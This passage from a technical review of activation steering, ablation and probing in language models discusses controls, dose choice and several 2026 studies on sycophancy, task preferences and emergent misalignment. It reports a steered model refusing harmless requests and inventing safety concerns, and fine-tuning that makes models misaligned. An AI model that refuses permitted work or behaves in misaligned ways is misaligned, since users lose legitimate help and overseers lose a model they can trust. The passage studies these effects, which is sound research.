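Researchers also have to choose which layers and tokens to change. Steering at one layer is often enough, because later layers receive the added vector. Ablating at one layer can fail because later layers add the removed component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed its direction at all of the model's 80 layers.

### Choosing the dose

A dose is hard to interpret without its unit. In the study of output language, Srivastav measures α in multiples of the average distance between the two languages' hidden states. Others use a fraction of a typical hidden state's length. If hidden states have length 100 and the group averages are 4 apart, a dose of 5 in the first unit adds a vector of length 20, and a dose of 0.06 in the second adds one of length 6. Papers can make doses comparable by also reporting the relative size of the change, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where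 h′ is the new hidden state.

Steering with a very large vector doesn't test the model's normal behaviour, because it can activate computations that ordinary inputs never activate. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examined published steering work that added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

It is therefore better to test a range of positive and negative doses, starting with small ones. If the direction controls the trait, the trait should increase steadily as α rises and decrease as α becomes negative, until it reaches a ceiling or floor. *Many Are My Names* (2026) recommends steering both ways because this shows what a direction suppresses as well as what it promotes.

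### Comparing with random directions

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change what it writes, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this control in *SteerCheck*. They computed a mean-difference vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and added it at layer 28. This shifted the model's log-odds by 4.23 towards the non-sycophantic of two answers. The average shift across 320 random directions was 1.12, or 26.5% of that, and none reached 4.23.

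The average for random directions is surprisingly high. It would be about zero if the effect were proportional to the vector added, since a random vector and its opposite are equally likely. Disturbing the model in almost any way seems to make it look less sycophantic on this test. But subtracting the real vector shifted the score by −3.90, nearly equal and opposite to the effect of adding it, which a general disturbance can't explain.

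Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, as Quemy's experiment on GPT-2 showed. Luo and colleagues therefore matched their vectors by their effect on unrelated text. They ran neutral prompts with and without steering and compared the next-token probabilities, p without steering and q with it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. Every vector was scaled to give an average divergence of about 0.1, without reference to its effect on sycophancy.

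Even with matched doses, comparison with random directions is a fairly weak test. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the one being tested, so the comparison shows only that the tested direction works better than an unrelated one. Luo and colleagues also tried directions that partly overlapped with theirs. Those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to their direction had 73% of the full effect, so quite different vectors can steer the same behaviour.

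Shuffled labels, which make a good baseline for probes, are harder to interpret here. Luo and colleagues randomly swapped the two examples within each pair and recomputed the direction 320 times. Four of these shuffled directions had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction failed the study's strict significance test (p = 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01). However, all four had cosines above 0.80 with the real direction, and a quarter of the shuffled directions had cosines of at least 0.5. If the differences within pairs mostly lie along one line, random swaps leave a small component along that line, which becomes large when the direction is scaled to full strength. Using more pairs doesn't prevent this. A paper that uses this control should therefore report how closely the shuffled directions match the real one.

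### Scoring what the model writes

High doses can make a model incoherent, which can be mistaken for successful steering. For example, a vector that turns the text into gibberish will lower the measured rate of sycophancy, because gibberish isn't sycophantic. Researchers should report coherence at every dose, or compare methods at the same level of coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does the latter by searching for the dose at which the coherence score is 80 and reporting the trait score there. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* points out that nearly all evaluations use a single turn, so they would not detect damage that builds up over a conversation.

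Changing the activations can have side effects even when the text stays fluent. The divergence on neutral prompts measures some of these, and standard tests of ability measure others, as in Lu and colleagues' work on capping activations along the Assistant Axis.

Researchers should choose the direction, layer and steering strength without using the scoring prompts, and the score should measure the behaviour itself. In a further experiment with 1,024 new factual claims, Luo and colleagues found that steering moved the log-odds in the intended direction in Qwen3-14B, but did not reliably increase the number of correct answers in any of three models.

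A test of sycophancy also needs prompts in which the user is right. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored two models in two ways, and in all four cases steering raised the score for correct answers when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector seemed to make the model contradict users in general. Buchan found a similar problem in a test on established facts.

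Raters shouldn't know which replies came from the steered model. Three people rated free-form replies to the same 64 facts. Steering raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate of correct replies by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B the changes were 2 points and zero. This nearly reversed the earlier result, in which Qwen had passed on one of its two scores and DeepSeek on neither. A vector that works on multiple-choice answers may therefore have little effect on free text, and vice versa. Luo and colleagues had also hoped to use a language model as the judge, but it didn't agree with the human raters closely enough (its F1 score was 0.56, and they had required 0.80).

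### Controls for ablation

*From Behavior to Mechanism* gives a good example of a controlled ablation. It studies a model whose replies sometimes derail, and fits a separate direction on each half of its items. Ablating the direction from the first half reduced derailments from 21 to 9 in 50 replies, and ablating the one from the second half reduced them from 23 to 5. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. As a control, ablating a random direction also affected the model, changing the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in one case and 44 in the other, but it didn't reduce derailments.

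A random direction is often too weak a control for ablation. On average it carries only 1/D of a hidden state's squared length, where D is the number of coordinates, while a trait direction may carry much more. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore also uses as controls random directions whose projections vary as much as the probe's, to within 20%. If ablating the trait direction does more damage than ablating these, the difference can't be due to the amount of variance removed.

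An ablation that doesn't change the behaviour is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the trait. If two coordinates carry the trait and the probe reads only the first, ablating the probe's direction removes the first copy, but the model can still use the second. *Refit the Probe* recommends fitting a new probe after the ablation to check whether the information is gone. *Many Are My Names* describes the same problem with the components of sparse autoencoders. Ablating one component rarely changed the behaviour, even when the researchers already knew the two were connected.

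### From a language plot to an intervention

Srivastav's study applies the whole process to a property that is easy to measure, the language of a model's reply. It covers seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, the study chose as its direction the one of the first 150 principal components with the largest Cohen's d on translated sentence pairs. The steering experiments used prompts from a different collection.

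The clearest result comes from Qwen 3.5-2B at layer 18, with a steering strength of 5 times the average distance between English and Chinese activations. With English prompts, 99.4% of the characters in the steered replies were Chinese, compared with 2.7% under a random vector of equal length. Steering toward English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector left it at 86.6%. Four larger models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each switched language completely in at least one setting for each direction, though the best layers differed between models.

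Random vectors did have an effect in some of the larger Qwen models, which drifted noticeably towards English when Srivastav added the vectors to Chinese prompts. This suggests that English is partly a default. In every model tested this way, steering towards English also worked in more settings than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of replies steered towards English were successful and not repetitive, compared with 6.6% of those steered towards Chinese.

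The component chosen by its effect size also did better than a mean difference. With changes of matched size in Qwen 3.5-2B, it switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, against 11.2% for the mean difference, and Chinese to English in 47.5%, against 25.2%. However, simply asking for Chinese also worked well, succeeding 83% of the time, compared with 90% for steering at a good setting and 95% for both together.

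Srivastav checked for side effects with 200 school science questions, again on Qwen 3.5-2B:

| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Valid answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Asked to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Someone who looked only at how often the model reasoned in Chinese would choose the strong dose, which made the model useless. The moderate dose mainly damaged the format of the answers, since 92.5% of validly formatted answers were correct. In a separate check, a blinded language model compared steered and unsteered replies. Even among 18 of the most successful Chinese-to-English cases, it judged that only 13 preserved the facts and 2 contradicted them.

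Ablation gave a less complete result. Srivastav used the version that restores the mean, which moved each hidden state to the midpoint between the languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, ablating at layer 24, the last layer, cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, but ablating at early and middle layers had little effect. Srivastav interprets the drop as a fallback to English and doesn't claim that the axis is strictly necessary. The small effect at earlier layers is hard to interpret because Srivastav ablated one layer at a time, so later layers could have restored the component.

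Output language is a much easier target than a behavioural trait. A program can count Chinese characters, which leaves little room for dispute. Scoring sycophancy requires judging whether the reply is too agreeable, which depends on the facts and on what the user said. A steering method that works this well for language could do far worse on a trait, and the failure would be harder to notice.

### Steering a model's choices

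In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied a model's preferences between tasks, which are closer to a trait. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks and recorded which one it completed. From these choices they estimated a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks, so the scores describe the model's behaviour. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87, or at 0.83 when the probe had seen no tasks on the same topic. A probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse.

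One experiment steered the model's choice between two tasks by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one (the steered task) and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. The change was made at layer 23 for 150 pairs of tasks, each presented in both orders so that a habit of picking the first task couldn't produce the result. As the steering strength went from −0.06 to +0.06 times the average length of the hidden states, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect.

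The swing from 0.01 to 0.99 is about as large as a steering effect can be. Gilg and colleagues chose the endpoint of 0.06 after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 pairs included a task they had used to choose the layer, but neither could plausibly account for a swing that large. A bigger question is whether the direction represents preference or just makes one task stand out. The direction also steered the model when it was playing other characters, even towards tasks that went against the character's instructions, so obedience to the character is unlikely to explain the effect. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on salience.

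Some evidence against salience comes from conversations with no second task. With negative steering, the model refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns. With positive steering, it turned down work as beneath it, and when asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it answered 12. These examples are consistent with steering changing how the model evaluates tasks, but they come from only a few transcripts.

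When Gilg and colleagues ablated the direction, the model made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. Ablating random directions changed more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%. The researchers suggest that many directions contribute to the choice, so removing this one has little effect, while removing a random direction may disturb several of them.

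Removing the whole projection without restoring the mean may also explain the result. If random directions overlapped more with a large component shared by all hidden states, removing them would have moved the hidden states further. Reporting the size of each change would help settle this. In either case, the direction is controllable in Gemma, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses it.

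The steering result also didn't replicate in a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering at the best layer produced a swing of only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

### Removing a persona during training

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether this depends on directions that exist before fine-tuning.

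Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same replies twice, once with a system prompt describing the writer as reckless and once with one describing the writer as careful. The differences between the hidden states gave up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If these perpendicular unit vectors are the columns of a matrix Q, the formula for removing them all is

h ← h − QQᵀh

With one column this is ordinary ablation without restoring the mean.

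Nadaf first steered the original model along the leading direction at each of the three layers. The steering strength was a fraction of a typical hidden state's length. A reply counted as misaligned only if a judge model also found it coherent.

| Dose | Misaligned replies | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
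| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Misalignment rose steadily up to a steering strength of 0.30, then seemed to vanish because most replies became incoherent. Of the few replies still coherent at 0.50, 87% were misaligned. A random vector of equal length produced no misalignment up to 0.30. At 0.50, it left 86.9% of replies coherent, another sign that vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts.

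In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace at every step, then tested the model without the removal. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of replies to a broad set of questions misaligned. Removing the subspace during training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace gave 27.5%. The result held when Nadaf first excluded the part of the subspace that overlapped with the Assistant direction.

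The model also lost the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn. On questions from its training domain, the rate of bad advice fell from 90.2% to zero, although Nadaf had required it to stay within 5 points. Nadaf measured both outcomes with the same alignment score, so anything that improves all replies lowers both rates. The experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the model's ability to play a bad character.

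The fine-tuning may also have had little effect once the subspace was restored. The model had learned with part of its hidden states missing, and Nadaf tested it with that part back in place. The random control would barely reveal this problem, because removing four random directions takes away, on average, only 4/5,120 of a hidden state's squared length. Nadaf used only one random subspace and didn't run a control that removed as much of the hidden state as removing the real subspace did.

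Projecting the subspace out of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the projection. The projection stops training updates from writing directly along the subspace, but the updates can still change the inputs to existing weights that write along it. The comparison isn't exact, because Nadaf trained only two types of weight matrix in this experiment and seven in the other.

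Steering away from a persona during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 7-billion-parameter model, where subtracting a persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the constant offset. Ablation adds no constant offset for training to cancel, so negative steering is not a substitute for it.

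Removing the subspace during training tests whether misalignment can form without it. To test whether an already misaligned model depends on the subspace, Nadaf ablated it from a model that someone else had fine-tuned on bad advice. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while ablating a random subspace left it at 28.2%. About two-thirds of the misalignment remained, either because the model has other ways to produce it or because ablating three layers after training is a weaker intervention than removing the subspace during training.

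## Why a direction can be readable and still not steer

Gilg and colleagues' preference probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma-3-27B, but it steered only Gemma. A probe may fail to steer because some of its weights cancel noise instead of tracking the trait, because the researcher steered in the wrong part of the model, or because the model holds the information without using it for that behaviour. Another intervention may still work in the first two cases, but probably none will in the third.

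### A probe also cancels noise

Suppose a sound engineer records a singer in a room with a humming fridge. One microphone picks up the voice and the hum, and a second, beside the fridge, picks up only the hum. Subtracting the second signal from the first isolates the voice, so the second microphone gets a large negative weight, even though quietening the fridge wouldn't make the singer louder.

The engineer's weights are a *filter*, a recipe for reading the voice from the microphones. The *pattern* is what the voice itself changes, which is the first microphone's signal and not the second's. A discriminant probe is a filter in this sense, and the mean difference is the pattern. Multiplying the filter by the covariance recovers the pattern. If w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, then

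Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ

The covariance of all the hidden states pooled together works too. It equals Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of examples with the trait, so

(Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ)w = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ

The bracket on the right is a positive number, so the result still points in the same direction as Δμ. In the earlier two-coordinate example, this step removes the probe's negative weight on warmth.

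Adding Δμ to the hidden state of a candid reply moves it in the direction from the average candid reply to the average sycophantic one. Adding w also changes coordinates on which the two groups have the same average, which may not affect the trait and may disturb something else. This is a reason to expect Δμ to steer better, but not a proof, because the effect depends on the later layers, which the equation doesn't describe.

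Sadeghi and Becker tested the prediction by steering the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models along the directions they had used as probes, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. The best probes were near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-group variance per coordinate. They steered with directions ranging from λ = 0.001τ up to the mean difference. They set the steering strength for each direction to produce the same small KL divergence on neutral Wikipedia sentences, so that none could steer better merely by disturbing the model more.

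For truthfulness, they measured how far steering widened the log-probability gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". The table gives each direction's effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
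| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

In all six cases, steering worked best at a larger λ than probing did, between 10τ and 316τ. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. The best direction for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all.

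Much of this would follow if only the part of a push along Δμ changed the behaviour. A direction's relative effect would then be its cosine with Δμ multiplied by its relative dose. At λ = τ, the cosine was below 0.5, and the relative dose was only 1.3 to 1.5 with the side effect held fixed. For truthfulness, this predicts relative effects of 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, somewhat above the measured 0.21 and 0.25. In Gemma, it predicts 0.33, below the measured 0.64.

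The study gives less evidence that the mean difference itself is the best steering vector. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the mean difference beat the mean difference by 27–56% on held-out reviews. Much of that advantage came from a mismatch in the texts. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, but the steered prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. In one matched test, on truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost two-thirds of its effect.

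Anyone who wants to steer with a probe should therefore also try the mean difference. Some probes steer nearly as well, though. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a trivia question, the probe direction had 73–100% as much effect as the mean difference on how often the model replaced an uncertain wrong answer with "I don't know".

### Steering in the wrong place

A trait can remain readable in layers where steering no longer changes it. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on a Llama model, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Between those layers, the effect of steering along the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011 on their log-probability scale. A tighter limit on side effects can't explain the drop, because they set the limit separately for each layer and it was loosest at layer 28.

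Steering sentiment, by contrast, worked nearly four times as well at layer 28 of Llama as at layer 10. This may be because the sentiment test measured only the next word, which the last layers influence directly, while the truthfulness test scored whole answers. In both cases, probe accuracy would have been a poor guide to which layer to steer, since it hardly changed across layers.

The choice of component may also matter. Each layer writes to the residual stream through its attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares steering at these sites in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. A user then objected ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?") and the models answered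 again.

Logistic-regression probes distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples with 99.6% accuracy in Gemma's residual stream and 97.3% in its feed-forward outputs. Genadi and colleagues used the probes' weights as steering vectors. The table shows how often the model's second answer was correct and how often it abandoned a correct first answer.

| Intervention | Gemma, correct second answer | Gemma, abandoned | Llama, correct second answer | Llama, abandoned |
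|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 40.7% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Probe, residual stream | 46.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| Probe, feed-forward | 39.6% | 43.9% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Probe, attention heads | 53.6% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| Random, feed-forward | 45.1% | 42.6% | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| Random, attention heads | 42.7% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 48.1% | 40.7% | 48.2% | 37.5% |

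Steering Gemma's residual stream raised accuracy after pushback by 4.3 points, not much more than a random vector in the feed-forward outputs did. Gemma still abandoned correct answers about as often as before, so the gain came from correcting wrong first answers, not from reducing sycophancy. Steering Gemma's attention heads raised accuracy by 11 points, but by the same calculation, only about 5 of those points came from resisting the user. In Llama, the whole gain came from resisting the user.

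The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If that is the size, steering the heads reduced the number of abandoned answers in Gemma from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. In Llama it reduced them from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is convincing even compared with the random vector's 42.7%. On two other question sets, Llama's reductions were much smaller (5 and 7 points), and Gemma's were 8 and 1 points.

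Steering sycophancy through the attention heads also changes the residual stream. In a standard transformer such as Llama, a head's output passes through a fixed matrix and is added to the residual stream, so adding a constant vector to that output is the same as adding some other constant vector to the residual stream at that layer. Steering many heads adds several such vectors at several layers. The Llama result therefore shows that an effective residual-stream intervention exists, but that the probe trained on the residual stream did not yield it.

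Genadi and colleagues also found that the heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. They suggest that steering works by reducing this attention. But adding a vector to a head's output leaves that head's attention unchanged, so at most it could change what heads in later layers attend to.

#### Whether the probe had seen the reply

A probe's 99.6% accuracy may be weak evidence that it detects a tendency to give in if it reads activations from after the model has already given in. Genadi and colleagues don't specify which token they read, and their contrasting examples include the model's second answer. The sycophantic answer begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", and the other begins "I understand your doubt, but actually". A probe could tell these apart by their wording alone. Accuracy was already high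 in the early layers, which is what we would expect if much of the signal came from the wording.

Aamir and Bin Adil read the hidden state just before the second answer and found an AUROC of at most 0.58 on held-out questions for much the same behaviour. Their models were smaller and they used mean differences, so token position may not explain the whole gap.

If the residual-stream probe learned the wording of apologies, its weak effect on sycophancy is unsurprising, because a model can apologise without changing its answer. In one published example, the steered model wrote "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" and then repeated its original, correct answer about dinosaurs. Before looking for a better site, a researcher should therefore retrain the probe at the last token before the reply.

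### Weights on features the output ignores

A direction can contain many components, only some of which affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* separates the components of a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model read factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, and replied True or False. A sparse autoencoder approximated its layer-20 hidden state as a sum of feature vectors dᵢ, each multiplied by an activation fᵢ. The score along the truth direction w is then roughly

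w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

The study ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how strongly the probe weights each feature. It also ranked them by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between True and False. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. This overlap is small but above chance, which would put fewer than one feature in both top-100 lists.

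Ablating 54 features that ranked high in both rankings changed the model's answer to 27% of the statements. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered True or False every time. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

Part of the difference arises because the shared features were chosen for their apparent influence on the output. The gap was also much narrower on statements not used in the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. But influence on the output as measured by small changes can't fully explain the difference, since ablating the 16 features that ranked highest for it changed only 5.4% of answers.

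Noise cancelling is unlikely to be the cause here, because the study found its truth direction by regressing the hidden states on the labels, which gives something closer to a mean difference than to a discriminant. A mean difference includes every feature that differs, on average, between true and false statements, and some of these features therefore seem to have little effect on the answer.

Ablating the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so these results about features within it don't show that the direction has no effect. A changed answer also isn't necessarily a more honest one. Removing 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may control a preference for the word "True" as much as anything about truth.

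### Information that the model doesn't use

The argument that a model can encode a property without using it goes back largely to Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

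| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information damaged its predictions far more than the control did. Removing phrase-boundary information did no damage, although probes could read it with 83–85% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage (0.085).

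The table describes hidden states for words that BERT could see and could predict mostly by copying. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries in this harder task. These tests changed the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier ones. The finding that the boundaries are idle therefore applies only to one task and one stage of the computation.

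#### Two equally accurate probes

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) describes what looks like a clean example of a behavioural trait whose direction is readable but does not steer. Two probes read the same layer of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B through the same sparse autoencoder. The probe for willingness to take risks had an R² of 0.795, and the one for eagerness to use tools had an R² of 0.792. The two directions were almost perpendicular.

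Yap converted each probe into a steering vector and tested it in 50 scenarios where the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. At the highest dose tested, the tool-use vector raised the number of actions other than asking the user from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario (d = 0.39). Yap reports an effect of zero for the risk vector on the same measure. The risk vector's main effect was to stop the model from acting, leaving 70% of scenarios with no tool calls, compared with 38% without steering. Yap concludes that the risk direction is "causally inert".

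That claim is too strong, because a middle dose of the risk vector raised Yap's own measure of risk-taking, the share of actions that ran code or wrote files, by d = 0.40. At the same dose, the risk vector's effect on actions other than asking the user was d = 0.26, compared with 0.62 for the tool-use vector. With 50 scenarios per condition, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference between the two vectors is suggestive at best.

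The risk probe may also have been detecting something other than risk. Yap took the probe's labels from prompts meant to elicit high or low levels of each trait, and generated those prompts from a small set of templates. A probe that had learned the templates' wording could have a high R² without giving a useful steering vector.

#### Paper losses and realised losses

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) gives better evidence that a readable property didn't affect behaviour. Walsh and Barkett studied the realisation effect, the behavioural economics finding that people take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled loss. They gave Gemma 3 4B scenarios about gains and losses, then asked it for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5.

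Walsh and Barkett computed a direction at layer 18 as the mean difference between settled and open outcomes across 756 matched pairs of prompts. In 91% of 756 held-out pairs, the settled prompt had the higher projection. The figure was 93% for 28 pairs written by another language model and 81% for the prompts that asked for a wager. Steering with this direction left the median wager and risk level unchanged at every dose. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered, which looks like a slight general disturbance.

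There is also evidence that doesn't depend on steering. If Gemma used the direction to choose wagers, pairs with a large difference in projection should have a large difference in wager. The correlation between these differences was 0.07, and for the risk level it was 0.001. Across all prompts, the wager rose by 84 francs per standard deviation of projection, but by only 5 francs after controlling for features such as the topic and the amount of money. A plot of projections against wagers without those controls would have made the direction look useful.

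The failure to steer is less surprising given that the models' ordinary behaviour showed no clear realisation effect for the direction to control. In a larger test of 25 models, responses varied with the description of the loss but did not follow the human pattern, and larger settled losses tended to go with higher wagers. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to classify each outcome as settled or open, it was right only 52% of the time. The distinction was easy to read from Gemma's hidden states, but the model hardly used it even when asked directly.

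#### Relations between shapes

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, found an even larger gap in a task with objective answers. They gave eight language models the coordinates of engineering sketches as text. The task was to identify which of eight relations, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint, held between two shapes. On matched test pairs, the probes had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.73, where guessing gives 0.125. The models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

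A model's preference for certain answer words explains a little of the gap. Correcting for it raised the models' scores to between 0.14 and 0.38. A more basic problem is that the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models received none. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 400 examples, the scores rose from at most 0.14 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use existing information in their answers, or it may have taught them something new about geometry.

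It is also uncertain whether the models had already computed the relations or the probes computed them from other information. A set of decision trees trained on the raw coordinates reached about 0.70, so the relations can be derived from numbers that any good record of the input would contain. With only 400 training examples, however, probes on hidden states scored above 0.61, while the trees scored at most 0.48. The hidden states therefore make the relations easier to extract, even if the relations are not fully computed there.

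Liang and colleagues tried to change the answer from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding the mean difference to the hidden states of both shapes. This worked in at most 7% of cases, while random directions worked in up to 8.2%. A shared vector may fail because the change needed to produce a relation differs from pair to pair. To make one pair of lines parallel, the first line might have to turn 40 degrees clockwise, while in the next pair it might have to turn 15 degrees counterclockwise. Adding the same vector can't do both, even if the model computes the relation from the angles and uses it.

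### What a failed intervention may have missed

When a direction fails to steer a model, its defenders can always reply that the intervention used the wrong dose. This reply can be reasonable. A researcher who had tested Yap's vector for autonomy only at a dose of 1 or only at 5 would have reported a failure. At 1, the model asked the user slightly more questions than before (1.46 per scenario against 1.04), and at 5 it stopped using tools altogether. But at 2, it asked almost no questions, and its other actions rose from 0.30 to 2.10.

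The same vector also had almost no effect when Yap added it only during generation. At a dose of 2, its effect on actions was d = 1.01 when added at every token, 0.61 when added only to the prompt, and 0.02 when added only to the tokens the model generated. Yap concludes that the choice between asking and acting is made while the model processes the prompt. Qwen 3.5 uses an unusual mixture of layers, so other models may differ. But researchers who add a vector only during generation should also test it on the prompt before they report a null result.

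Both objections apply to the realisation study. Walsh and Barkett steered one layer, at the final token only, with doses up to 150. On the prompts they steered, the natural gap in projection between settled and open outcomes averaged 137. If they measured that gap along the same unit vector, even their highest dose was only slightly larger than the average difference between an open outcome and a settled one. They argue that if the dose were merely too weak, reversing the vector should still have reversed the effect. But a dose too weak to change the answer in one direction will usually be too weak in the other.

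It is harder to argue that the vectors Liang and colleagues added were too small, at least for Llama. They tested two layers and added vectors of length up to 8. Sadeghi and Becker report that, at one of those layers, hidden states in the instruction-tuned version of the same model have a typical length of about 10. Adding a vector of length 8 should have been enough to change the answer if a shared direction could control it at all.

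Redundancy is a particular problem for ablation, as the earlier example of a trait held in two coordinates showed. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions to make the start of a phrase unreadable in BERT, although the property has only two values. Removing many directions can also damage the model, whichever directions are chosen. For one detailed set of grammatical labels, they removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but removing 738 random dimensions was enough to cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%.

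Redundancy can weaken steering too. If later layers combine several copies of a signal, changing one copy may have little effect while the others stay the same. Steering along several directions at once or repeating the intervention at several layers would test this.

These objections could be used to explain away any failure to steer, so a researcher needs a way to answer them. The best is a positive control, a trait that the same procedure does steer at the same layer, tokens and relative dose. Yap's tool-use vector is nearly such a control for the risk vector, so that comparison is useful despite its small sample. Walsh and Barkett tried to steer Gemma's classification of outcomes as a control, but the share classified as "settled" rose only from 14% to 20%. Since their procedure barely changed even a direct judgement about the property, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that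 the model doesn't use the direction.

### Steering where decoding fails

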